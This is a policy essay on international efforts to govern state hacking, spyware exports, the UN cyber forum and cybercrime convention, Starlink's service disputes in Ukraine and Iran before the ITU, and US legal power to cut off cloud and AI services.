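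Russia can block new controls but cannot remove existing ones by itself, because both adding and removing controls require consensus. It has reportedly blocked controls on quantum technology since 2022. Governments have begun to work around Russia's veto. In September 2025 the EU for the first time added items to its own list that the international groups had not adopted, and the United States set its limits on AI chips outside the arrangement. States could add new kinds of spyware in the same way, but there would then be several lists instead of one.

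Software is also hard to control because it can cross a border without passing through customs. A vendor may also keep the program on its own servers and let a foreign customer log in, and governments have not settled how export controls should apply to such access. According to WorldECR (2025), the United States exempts some cloud-based software if end-to-end encryption keeps the cloud provider from reading it, but not for customers on restricted lists.

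But spyware needs constant maintenance. Apple and Google keep repairing the flaws it depends on, so a customer who loses the vendor's support may soon have a tool that no longer works on updated phones. A government that can order the vendor to stop that support keeps some leverage over the customer after the sale. It has much less leverage if the customer bought an exploit or a testing tool that can be copied and run without the vendor.

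Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, argues that states should work towards binding, enforceable rules. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 suggests that binding rules would not be enough. It requires its members (113 by early 2024) to assess whether buyers might use conventional weapons to violate human rights, and it forbids some sales outright. But it leaves enforcement to each member, and the Stimson Center notes that critics accuse some members of still arming likely abusers. A spyware treaty on this model would give courts and parliaments firmer grounds for challenging a sale, but the vendor's own government, which may also be a customer, would still issue the licence.

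## The Digital Geneva Convention and later proposals for a cyber treaty

Export controls restrict the companies that sell hacking tools but leave governments free to use them. In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed a treaty to restrain governments. He made the case in a speech at a security conference in San Francisco and in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). The name refers to the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime. Smith wanted a similar treaty to protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime.

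Two months later the company published three policy papers, as Nextgov's *Microsoft Outlines Cyber Geneva Convention Proposal* (2017) reported. One listed duties for governments, another listed promises for technology companies, and the third described an organisation that would identify who had carried out an attack.

### Governments by treaty, companies by pledge

Microsoft's *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents. It proposes ten clauses that would legally bind states. Microsoft's *A Tech Accord to protect people in cyberspace* proposes six promises by technology companies, which would not be legally binding.

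| Subject | Governments would have to | Companies would promise to |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Spare hospitals, power companies, financial systems and cloud services | Help no government attack any customer's systems |
| Software flaws | Adopt a clear policy that favours telling the manufacturer | Refuse to trade flaws for offensive purposes, and fix them together |
| Commercial products | Neither insert nor demand backdoors | Send patches to all users at the same time |
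| Cyber weapons | Develop them with restraint, keep them secure and stop their spread | Help no government exploit or undermine mass-market products |
| Response to an attack | Assist private efforts to contain it and recover | Assist governments and one another |

The chemical convention requires each government to regulate its companies, whereas Microsoft's proposal mostly restricted what governments themselves could do. Only the clause on the spread of cyber weapons would have led states to police private firms, by using law enforcement and financial sanctions against anyone who distributed such weapons. That could have applied to spyware vendors but not to cloud providers. The ban on attacking cloud services would also have protected Microsoft's own business.

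In return, Smith said, the technology industry should act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland" that protected customers everywhere and did not help anyone attack them. A company that broke this promise would have risked damage to its reputation but no legal penalty. The promise also did not cover whether a company could stop serving a customer.

### An attribution body modelled on the IAEA

Attackers route their traffic through computers in other countries, and evidence of the attacks is scattered among victims, telecoms operators and technology firms. In 2016 Microsoft suggested an international body to examine the evidence. CyberScoop reported that the company pointed to the IAEA as a model because of its technical expertise and international board. Smith repeated the comparison in 2017 but admitted that no analogy was perfect.

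Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* proposes a non-governmental attribution body led by the private sector. It would take only the most serious cases, such as attacks on power and water utilities, payment clearing or the internet's domain name system. Outside experts would review its findings. Governments could contribute specialists but could not veto a report, and they alone would decide how to respond.

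The attribution body would have resembled the IAEA only loosely. Unlike nuclear inspectors, it would have started work only after an attack, using data that companies had agreed to share, and could not have entered the suspect's premises. It would also have reversed the usual roles by having the companies' experts investigate governments.

Nobody has created such a body with the backing of governments. According to the Internet Governance Project, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical experts from universities and technology companies, along with lawyers and policy specialists. Any such body would need members whom states friendly to the accused would believe. A panel of mainly American companies might struggle to convince them, even with sound evidence.

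### Why the proposal stalled

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed how much Microsoft was asking of governments. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret for its own use. Hackers obtained the agency's code for exploiting the flaw and published it in April. WannaCry used this code to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many users had not installed it. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

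Smith responded by renewing the call for a convention, according to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*. Microsoft's clauses would have held North Korea responsible for the damage to hospitals, but they would also have required the United States to explain why it kept the flaw secret and how it lost control of the code. Governments with skilled hackers had little reason to accept such rules, and none put the convention forward for negotiation.

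Governments also disagreed about what a treaty should cover. *Privatized Cybersecurity Law* (Kilovaty, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who saw deep disagreements over which practices to outlaw and what the problem was. Western governments mainly wanted to prevent sabotage and theft, while Russia and China also wanted more control over information. In June 2017, four months after Smith's speech, a United Nations expert group on state conduct broke down over international law.

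American companies' claims to neutrality were also unconvincing, because a company that promises not to take sides must still obey its home state. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting customer data from several American companies, including Microsoft, under legal orders. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a law journal comment, judged that the industry pledge was perhaps the part most likely to succeed, since companies can adopt standards for themselves faster than states can agree on a treaty.

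### The Tech Accord and the Paris Call

The pledge did go ahead in April 2018, when 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and Dell, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all customers, to help users and developers improve their security, and to cooperate on fixing flaws and sharing information about threats. They also promised not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises".

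That last promise is narrower than the one Microsoft had suggested, which covered every customer anywhere. A company could argue that a foreign military network or a criminal gang was not innocent. The accord's four principles also omit the promise to send out patches simultaneously. Signatories agreed to report publicly on their progress but appointed no outside auditor. By June 2018 the accord had 45 members, but they did not include Amazon, Google or Apple, according to Digital Watch. Amazon and Google are two of today's three largest cloud providers.

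In November 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which governments, companies and campaign groups could sign. Its nine principles include protecting the basic systems that keep the internet running, defending elections, and discouraging private victims from "hacking back" at their attackers. The United States, Russia and China did not sign at first. The United States joined in 2021, and by spring 2022 the Call's supporters included 81 states and 706 companies and private organisations.

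The Paris Call brought states and companies into one agreement, which Microsoft's proposed treaty would not have done. It did this by making the commitments voluntary for everyone, so a government or company that ignores them does not violate a treaty or law.

### Companies as authors of the rules

Some critics objected that companies had too much influence over rules meant to govern them. In their 2022 essay *Corporate Involvement in International Cybersecurity Treaties*, Schneier and Tarah Wheeler complain that corporations led several of the Paris Call's working groups. Microsoft and the Finnish security company F-Secure, for example, helped chair the group on international norms. They compare this to putting Boeing or Northrop Grumman in charge of the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s. Kilovaty warns that technology companies are becoming lawmakers without any guarantee of accountability,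 transparency or fairness.

Microsoft had practical reasons for wanting a role in the treaty process. Smith pointed out that most of the targets, from undersea cables to smartphones, are privately owned, and that company engineers are usually the first to respond when a state attacks. In the year before the speech, Microsoft had used American court orders to take over 60 internet domains from a group it linked to a government. Kilovaty accepts that the company had good reasons to take the lead, but notes that state hacking also damages public trust in its products.

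The chemical industry likewise helped write its own rules, but it also accepted inspection under them, whereas Microsoft offered expertise and a promise. Schneier and Wheeler also do not want governments to write technical standards alone. They describe the International Telecommunication Union as slow and ineffective because states run it and largely exclude everyone else. They propose that trained diplomats do the negotiating, which would still let companies advise them.

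### Carnegie's treaty for critical infrastructure

A proposal from Carnegie Europe, a think tank in Brussels, would do more to change how companies operate. In *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*, Pawlak and Géry (2024) expect governments to resist new bans on attacks, so they focus more on duties to protect infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and transport.

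States would designate their critical operators and require them to meet security and safety standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization. States would also criminalise certain attacks, share information about threats and help one another during an incident. A separate chapter would provide for technical assistance to countries that could not meet these duties alone.

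Each state could decide which operators to include, so a cloud provider would fall under the treaty only if a government designated it. Pawlak and Géry think cost would discourage governments from designating every operator. Under a 2016 EU directive, most member states identified fewer than 500 essential operators, but Finland identified almost 11,000, many of them in health care, and then had to supervise them all.

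The treaty might also prohibit some state attacks. A list of protected targets could imply that attacks on anything else were allowed, so one proposal is to define the ban by an attack's effects. An attack on a wind farm's computers, for example, would be illegal if its consequences for citizens and businesses were serious enough. Negotiators would have to agree on how serious they must be.

Under Pawlak and Géry's proposal, governments would report whether and how they had carried out their duties, possibly on a fixed timetable. A permanent secretariat could support the process. Governments in a dispute would first consult each other and might then go to an arbitrator or a court. The proposal does not include international inspectors, so an operator would deal only with its own government. The arrangement resembles the weak reporting system of the biological weapons treaty.

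But national governments can inspect these companies. The EU's NIS II Directive lets national authorities carry out on-site checks of large cloud and data-centre providers. A treaty that spread such powers to other countries would place real duties on operators, even without foreign inspectors. It would do much less to restrain attackers. Pawlak and Géry concede that the states most often linked to hostile operations might never accept binding dispute settlement.

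### Limiting weapons that nobody can count

*Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention* (Ciglic, 2017) reported that more than 30 governments had acknowledged having offensive cyber capabilities. Ciglic, a Microsoft official, expected the true number to be higher because such arsenals are secret and intangible. In July 2026 a speaker from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group, described the same difficulty to diplomats in New York, saying that observers can count guns and follow troops but cannot watch computer code (transcript in United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). Malware can travel on a chip, and destroying one copy achieves little.

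Inspecting a cyberweapon, unlike counting missiles, could also make it useless. The inspector would learn which flaw the attack program used, and the program might stop working once the manufacturer repaired that flaw. A state's declaration of its tools might also be out of date within days, because stocks can change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Year 8 Report*.

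Proving who broke the rules is a further obstacle. A Microsoft paper on cyber norms attributes the difficulty of verifying compliance to anonymity and the lack of traceability. Identifying the attacker months later can support sanctions, but it is too late to stop the attack. WannaCry spread around the world within a day, but the US government did not publicly blame North Korea until seven months later.

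Supporters of a treaty reply that states can restrict the use of cyber weapons without counting them, as they did with expanding bullets in 1899. A ban on disabling hospitals would let a government keep its code secret, and the victims would notice a violation.

In September 2015 the United States and China each promised not to steal company secrets by hacking for commercial gain, and the G20 countries soon endorsed the principle. Security firms then recorded fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies, although the decline had begun before the deal. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have helped for a while, but it had no neutral body to judge whether China had kept its promise.

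Attributing cyberattacks has become technically easier since then. In April 2026 agencies in ten countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, issued a joint warning about networks of hijacked devices used by hackers linked to China. Such warnings show that several governments can agree on who is responsible, but they are less useful for persuading the accused country or its allies, so Microsoft's argument for an independent body still has some merit.

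Limits on conduct also leave a large gap. In early 2024, agencies from five countries warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were trying to establish access to American infrastructure that they could use in a future crisis. An intruder who is spying can look much like one who is preparing sabotage, and neither has yet caused the damage that a ban would forbid.

Governments may also be less willing to accept limits now than in 2017. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord reports that several have adopted more offensive strategies. The United States used cyber operations in its attacks on Iran and its capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

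### From voluntary norms to a permanent UN forum

The United Nations has produced the most widely accepted rules, but they are voluntary. Its first expert group on the subject, formed in 2004, failed because of American opposition, according to RUSI's *UN Norms*. A later group agreed on 11 norms in 2015. Under three of them, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, should protect their own, and should help other states whose infrastructure is under attack.

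The norm against damage applies only to activity "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law, so it adds little to what the law already forbids. Pawlak and Géry think that it offers less protection than general international law and that the UN commitments of 2015 have had a negligible impact.

A working group open to all UN members continued the talks until July 2025, when it agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The group did not open negotiations on a binding treaty, an omission that ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* welcomes. The forum held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December, one on specific security problems and one on helping countries build their defences.

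Rupp (2026), in *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, wants Europe to use the first group's opening two years to work on critical infrastructure. Carnegie's security duties would fit naturally into that work. But the mechanism decides by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* predicts practical gains, such as a better crisis contact system, rather than a treaty.

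Russia still wants a treaty. Its delegation pressed for legally binding agreements on "international information security" in July, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a report by the Russian association NAIIS. Russia circulated a revised outline for such a convention in 2023. Pawlak and Géry dismiss the proposal as too broad and as a use of international law for political advantage.

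The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, the companies' own alliance, now campaigns against this kind of treaty. At a panel in March 2026, it warned that a UN treaty on "ICT security" could undermine encryption and give states extensive control over internet infrastructure. The alliance's *Trick or Treaty* reports that Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, told the panel that autocracies often use "information security" to mean the security of the state.

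This does not contradict Microsoft's position in 2017, because the treaty it proposed then would have restricted government hacking and banned backdoors. Yet the companies also have a commercial interest in opposing state control of their networks. Their warnings about Russia's plans are also not arguments against a narrower treaty like Carnegie's.

Companies may have trouble making any case in the forum. A single state can exclude a non-governmental applicant without giving a reason, and states blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants. EU Cyber Direct says many of those blocked were operators and researchers with direct knowledge of the systems under discussion. If negotiators exclude them, they could repeat the mistake of the first controls on hacking software, which unintentionally applied to security researchers.

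### The cybercrime convention and service providers

The UN has adopted one binding treaty in this field, the Convention against Cybercrime of December 2024. It requires governments to criminalise offences such as hacking and online fraud, and to give police the power to obtain electronic evidence from companies. It does not limit cyberattacks by states.

When police investigate a fraud run from a rented cloud server, the convention requires national law to let them order the provider to preserve the relevant data, initially for up to 90 days, and then to hand it over. They can also order a foreign provider that offers its services in the country to hand over subscriber details, such as a customer's name and address. If the evidence is in another member state, the police can ask its authorities to obtain it under that state's law.

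Companies can also be liable for taking part in the offences, and each state may choose criminal, civil or administrative penalties. *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the Dutch government's treaty record in the Verdragenbank, shows that Vietnam made a declaration when it ratified. It declared that the convention would take effect only through its domestic law and that companies would face criminal charges only where its criminal code already allowed them. A provider could therefore face different penalties for the same conduct in two member states.

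The convention is not yet in force. It will take effect 90 days after 40 countries have ratified it. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The United States, home to the largest cloud providers, has not signed. The three countries that have ratified it, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all opted out of the clause on binding dispute settlement, which suggests that few countries would agree to use Carnegie's arbitrators.

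Reaching providers through national law works, and an older treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, also does it. The Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026, including the United States. Governments have agreed more readily to make companies help the police than to limit their own hacking.

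Industry and human rights groups fear that authoritarian governments will use the UN Cybercrime Convention against critics. Talks on an additional protocol, due in January 2027, could increase the burden on companies. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China has proposed liability for firms that provide advertising, technical support or payment services when they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using those services. If "technical support" included hosting, a cloud provider might have to watch its customers much more closely. Russia wants a longer list of crimes and wider surveillance powers. Britain wants states to show first that neither the convention nor any other international agreement already covers the problem.

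## Starlink and cloud providers: who may cut off a service

The UN cybercrime convention specifies when a provider must hand over a customer's data. No treaty specifies when a provider may stop serving a customer, and only satellite operators are bound by one that specifies when they must. SpaceX's Starlink has faced disputes over both issues. Critics accuse it of withholding service from Ukraine's army in wartime, while Iran's government accuses it of supplying service that Iran has forbidden. American law can also require cloud companies to drop customers they would rather keep.

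### The disputed events of September 2022

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. Western governments blamed Russia. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, and Musk switched it on within hours. Soldiers soon relied on it to direct artillery and fly drones. SpaceX decides where its dishes work, so it can cut off service in a district without touching any equipment there.

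Accounts conflict over what Musk did with this power that September. Walter Isaacson wrote in a 2023 biography that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend coverage to the port of Sevastopol because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

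Musk later also cited US sanctions on Crimea, which he said barred SpaceX from activating the service there without the government's approval. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Chavez (2026) writes that SpaceX needed no American order to limit Ukraine's use of the service. Both could be right, since the sanctions may have supported a refusal Musk would have made anyway.

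The other episode took place around Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in the area. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. Verfassungsblog's *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (2025), published shortly before the Reuters report, stated as fact that service had been shut down during an attack.

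A rule would have to distinguish between declining to extend coverage and cutting off service to troops during an advance, because only the cutoff takes away something they had planned around.

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink for Ukraine, which gave the US government a say in the terms. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. The next month he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and then promised never to do it.

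In February 2026 SpaceX used its control in Ukraine's favour. Russian forces had been fitting smuggled terminals to drones, so SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry drew up a list of approved terminals and SpaceX blocked the others. Ukrainian officials said Russian units lost their connections along the front.

### Two treaties that already cover the operator

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state answer for its companies more directly than the chemical convention does. The state bears international responsibility for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private firm carries them out. It must also authorise the firm's activities and keep them under "continuing supervision". This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted room for private business.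 The negotiators allowed companies into space but made a government responsible for each of them. The United States would therefore be responsible if a Starlink satellite breached the treaty, even though SpaceX is a private company.

The United States supervises mainly through licences. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for example, approves satellites and the frequencies they use. It could in principle attach conditions about continuity of service, but the treaty does not require any. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and makes states liable for damage, but it has no rules on whom an operator must serve or when it may stop. Its inspection clause covers installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, not satellites in orbit.

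The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), also a binding treaty, are more specific. Nobody may operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government responsible for it. A Starlink dish counts as a transmitting station because it sends signals to the satellite as well as receiving them. Under Resolution 22, an ITU decision that applies this rule to satellite services, dishes may transmit from a country only with that country's permission. If unauthorised dishes appear, the country must do what it can to stop them, and the government that registered the satellites must cooperate "to the maximum extent possible".

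That government may differ from the company's home state. SpaceX, an American company, registered much of Starlink's system through Norway, with the United States listed only as an associated government. A complaint about Starlink's service therefore went first to the Norwegian government.

These rules can require an operator to stop providing a service but never to continue it. Although Ukraine had welcomed Starlink, the Radio Regulations did not entitle the country to coverage.

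Licensing also gives a country some leverage, since it can refuse a licence or attach conditions. But the company's home state may push back. Verfassungsblog describes leaked State Department documents in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told officials to press for satellite approvals during trade talks, often naming Starlink. Lesotho granted its first satellite internet licence to Starlink after President Trump imposed a 50 percent tariff on the country.

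### Iran's complaint at the ITU

Iran detected Starlink terminals on its territory in September 2022, according to Rennó Nunes and Teixeira (2025), in *Global Fight Over Who Governs Communications Satellites Heats Up*. Mass protests had broken out that month after Mahsa Amini, a young woman, died in police custody. The US Treasury relaxed its sanctions to let companies offer Iranians more internet services, and Musk announced he was activating Starlink. Iran complained to the FCC and the UN Security Council, and in 2023 it took the matter to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, a panel of twelve specialists who interpret the ITU's radio rules.

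Iran had not licensed Starlink, but its engineers had connected to the internet through a Starlink terminal inside the country. Iran told the ITU board that the terminals had been brought in illegally and used subscriptions registered to foreign addresses. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records the board's rulings. The table summarizes the main exchanges.

| Date | Argument against disabling the terminals | The board's answer |
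|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Starlink's terms of service forbid use in unlicensed countries | A clause in a customer contract does not remove the operator's responsibility |
| March 2024 | An operator cannot practicably check where every terminal is | Users in Iran saw a warning in English and Persian, so the system evidently knew their location |
| June 2024 | SpaceX had disabled the terminals that Iran identified | In several other countries it had cut off unauthorised terminals by location |
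| March 2025 | Iran had not proved that unauthorised terminals were operating | Reliable reports showed that many were, and Iran did not have to find each one |
| July 2025 | Resolution 22 does not mean what the board says it means | It implies a duty to use any available means, including remote shutdown |
| November 2025 | Norway will not force its operator to act without an explicit rule | Norway must comply, and SpaceX had recently disabled more than 2,500 terminals elsewhere |
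| March 2026 | The board is exceeding its mandate | The board is within its mandate, and Norway is breaking the rules |

The 2,500 terminals had been near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. Iran has approved no terminals, so blocking service there would in one respect be simpler than SpaceX's later operation in Ukraine, where the company had to leave approved terminals connected.

The board heard SpaceX's position mostly from the two governments, which reported that the company did not market, sell or activate terminals in Iran. De Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran* reports that they also suggested the Iranian government itself might be using the service. But Musk has said publicly that Starlink is active in Iran (Dunya News, *Iran used Starlink in attacks on US forces*, 2026).

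The American legal argument has some force, because Resolution 22 does not mention remote shutdown and the board called the duty "implied". Governments are due to discuss unauthorised satellite transmissions at the world radio conference in 2027, and Washington takes this as proof that they have not yet agreed to the duty. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) show that board members disagreed with this inference. One member, Chantal Beaumier, said that governments proposing to amend the resolution wanted to make its expectations explicit and did not think the board had gone too far.

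The board also ruled that operators need not track terminals licensed in other countries or remove a territory from their coverage. Their duty begins once a government reports unauthorised use. The board repeatedly asked Iran to make its own efforts and complained that Iran had not described them. Iran replied that it lacked the equipment to find small, portable dishes across a large and mountainous country.

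The arrangement with Norway also protected the United States at first, because the board concluded in November 2025 that an associated government has no obligations under the regulations. By March 2026, however, some frequencies that the United States had registered in its own name were supporting Starlink, so the board addressed its demands to both Norway and the United States.

### A ruling without a penalty

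Iran asked the board to suspend Starlink's frequencies. The board replied in March 2026 that it had no authority to suspend them, even though it had found Norway in breach. One member, Edmund Yirenkyi Fianko, said the board had used all its tools. The board had already published the case on a dedicated web page, over American and Norwegian objections.

The board can remove satellite networks from the ITU's register of frequencies. At its summer 2026 meeting, it ordered the removal of a Chinese network after China failed to show that the network was still in use, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). Governments gave the board this power to stop countries from hoarding frequencies, but they did not give it a similar power over operators that serve a country without permission.

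Voluntary cooperation can still be quick. France complained that pirates in Iraq were using one of its satellites, and the interference stopped in February 2026 after Iraq acted. In the Starlink case, neither Norway nor the United States replied to the board before the summer meeting. The board repeated its demands and referred the difficulties with Resolution 22 to the 2027 conference. Press TV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026) reported that Iran summoned Norway's envoy in October and accused Norway of neglecting its duties as the registering state.

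The ITU established the facts fairly well without sending an inspector to SpaceX, using Iran's measurements, the warning on users' screens and the company's actions elsewhere. The process failed because the governments responsible for the company rejected the ruling.

### The objection that a shutdown would silence Iranians

Many supporters of human rights would be glad the ruling failed. Iran's authorities have repeatedly cut public internet access during unrest, including the deadly protests of January 2026. During these shutdowns, a hidden Starlink dish may be the only way to contact relatives or send out video of the shootings. By obeying the board, SpaceX would help the government complete its blackout.

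The licensing rule makes no exception for such cases. It requires a government's permission, whatever that government's reasons for refusing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Iran has ratified, protects the freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers", but the board is not responsible for applying it. When the United States raised the protests and the shutdown, an ITU official told the board that much of this seemed beyond its remit.

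Iran describes the same terminals as a security threat. In a January 2026 letter, its ambassador in Geneva claimed that "terrorist groups" had used them to coordinate sabotage, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). The government has an obvious interest in describing protesters this way, but armed groups can use a satellite connection as easily as demonstrators can.

Rennó Nunes and Teixeira, one of whom works for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, accept that Iran has a point against Starlink about its right to control radio frequencies, and they warn that ignoring such rights could endanger aviation and emergency services. But they fear that tougher rules would hurt the wrong companies. Some governments want operators to build control centres that can shut off terminals in real time and to track every terminal's location. SpaceX could afford this more easily than its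 smaller competitors. One of them, OneWeb, already works through local internet providers and has shown ITU meetings how it disconnects unauthorised users.

A record of every dish's position would help an operator obey the licensing rule, but police could also use it to find the owners. The board asked only that the terminals be disabled, not that SpaceX tell Iran where they were. Any stricter rule would need to keep that distinction.

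The United States is a poor advocate for the principle. After the January protests, it smuggled thousands of Starlink terminals into Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Dunya News, so it apparently helped create the unauthorised use it was supposed to help stop. It may also have equipped an opponent. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and that November the Washington Post reported that Iranian forces had used Starlink in attacks on American troops. SpaceX called the story "patently false" and said that neither it nor the Pentagon had any evidence of such use, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX denies media report on Iran's alleged use of Starlink* (2026). The Post stood by its report and the Pentagon disputed one detail, according to Stanciuc's *SpaceX demands Washington Post retraction over Iran Starlink report* (2026).

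### How American law can halt a cloud service

A cloud provider serving a foreign customer usually needs no radio licence there, so the ITU rules can't be used against it. The United States holds the most important legal power over the largest providers. Chavez calls the power to cut off a service the "kill switch" and traces it mainly to two laws.

The first is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can place a person or organisation on a sanctions list. American companies may then no longer do business with them unless an exemption or licence allows it, so a provider has to close their email accounts and rented servers. Deliberately violating these sanctions is a crime.

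The second is the Export Control Reform Act, under which the Commerce Department can forbid the supply of American technology to particular countries, users or uses. In June 2026 it ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared that a reported method of evading Fable's safeguards created serious cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and fixable. The company could not cut off only foreign nationals, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government later reversed the order. Chavez writes that the order was the government's first use of export controls to pull a working AI model off the market.

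The US government can also make American providers hand over data they hold abroad, or assist in surveillance. Chavez calls this the "long arm". Encryption offers some protection if only the customer has the key, but a service that has to process the data usually needs to read it.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted.

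Microsoft said that it had never stopped providing services to the ICC, and it told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected that testimony, after reports indicated that it had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose all service. If those reports are right, the court may have closed Khan's account itself, but only so that everyone else there could keep their email.

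The sanctions targeted one man but endangered the communications of a court with more than a hundred member states, none of which had agreed to them. Later in 2025, German media reported that the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed in Germany.

### Can anyone but Washington limit the power?

Chavez, who used to head public policy for Google's cloud business, argues that only the US government can solve this problem, because only the government can agree to limit its own power over providers. A provider under American law must obey a sanctions order whatever it has promised its customers, and a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, software and updates. Chavez therefore wants Washington to offer its allies binding rules, which would also help American providers keep their European customers.

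The argument is strong for cut-offs ordered by the US government, but other governments can cause them too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Nayara said Microsoft had acted on its reading of European Union sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An agreement that restrained only the US government would not have covered that case, or SpaceX's own decisions in Ukraine.

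#### Contracts and technical safeguards

The big providers now sell "sovereign" cloud services that promise customers more independence. Residents of the European Union run Amazon's version. Microsoft has pledged to challenge any order to suspend its European operations, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to suspend them. Google offers a cloud that can run with no outside connection.

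A contract cannot override a sanctions order, but these measures can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide. The isolated cloud offers the most protection, because nobody at the company's headquarters can switch it off remotely. The customer would still lose updates and support in a cut-off, and would have to accept a less convenient service until then.

Contracts can offer more protection when a company itself decides to cut off a service. A ministry could demand notice, a right to move its data elsewhere, and compensation. These terms suit a hospital that needs a month to change suppliers, but they would have been little help to soldiers near Kherson, who could not have waited for a court.

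#### European-owned services

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. It would sort services into four levels of assurance, from those that merely use infrastructure in Europe to those whose whole supply chain is free of foreign interference. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for their more sensitive work.

Chavez thinks this could cost billions of euros and achieve little. His best evidence comes from banking. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank that was already appealing a Swiss order revoking its licence. MBaer dropped its appeal the next day and went into liquidation, although the Treasury never made the measure final. A European cloud company that needs dollars or American customers could be just as exposed.

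Chavez probably undervalues the time that European ownership would give a government to negotiate or find another supplier. An American provider can close an account in minutes, whereas a European provider that loses access to American chips may be able to keep running the ones it has already installed for years. Governments have less choice in satellite internet, because OneWeb, the main European alternative, has only several hundred satellites, compared with Starlink's roughly ten thousand.

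#### An agreement between governments

Under Chavez's proposal, the US government could cut off an ally only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing an AI model. It would normally give notice, name the law it was using and allow time to fix the problem. It would also try lesser measures first. Even during a full cut-off, AI systems that support essential services such as health care would keep running. The terms would first appear in export deals and eventually become American law, since a president can quickly cancel an executive order.

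These rules would have helped in June 2026 by requiring Washington to choose a narrower measure than excluding every foreigner. It is less clear that they would have protected the ICC. An arrest warrant is not among the listed reasons, but the promises would apply only to allies and trusted partners that accept security commitments in return. The court is not a state, and Washington had singled it out as an adversary. Countries on poor terms with the United States would not receive the promises either, although they have the most reason to fear a cut-off.

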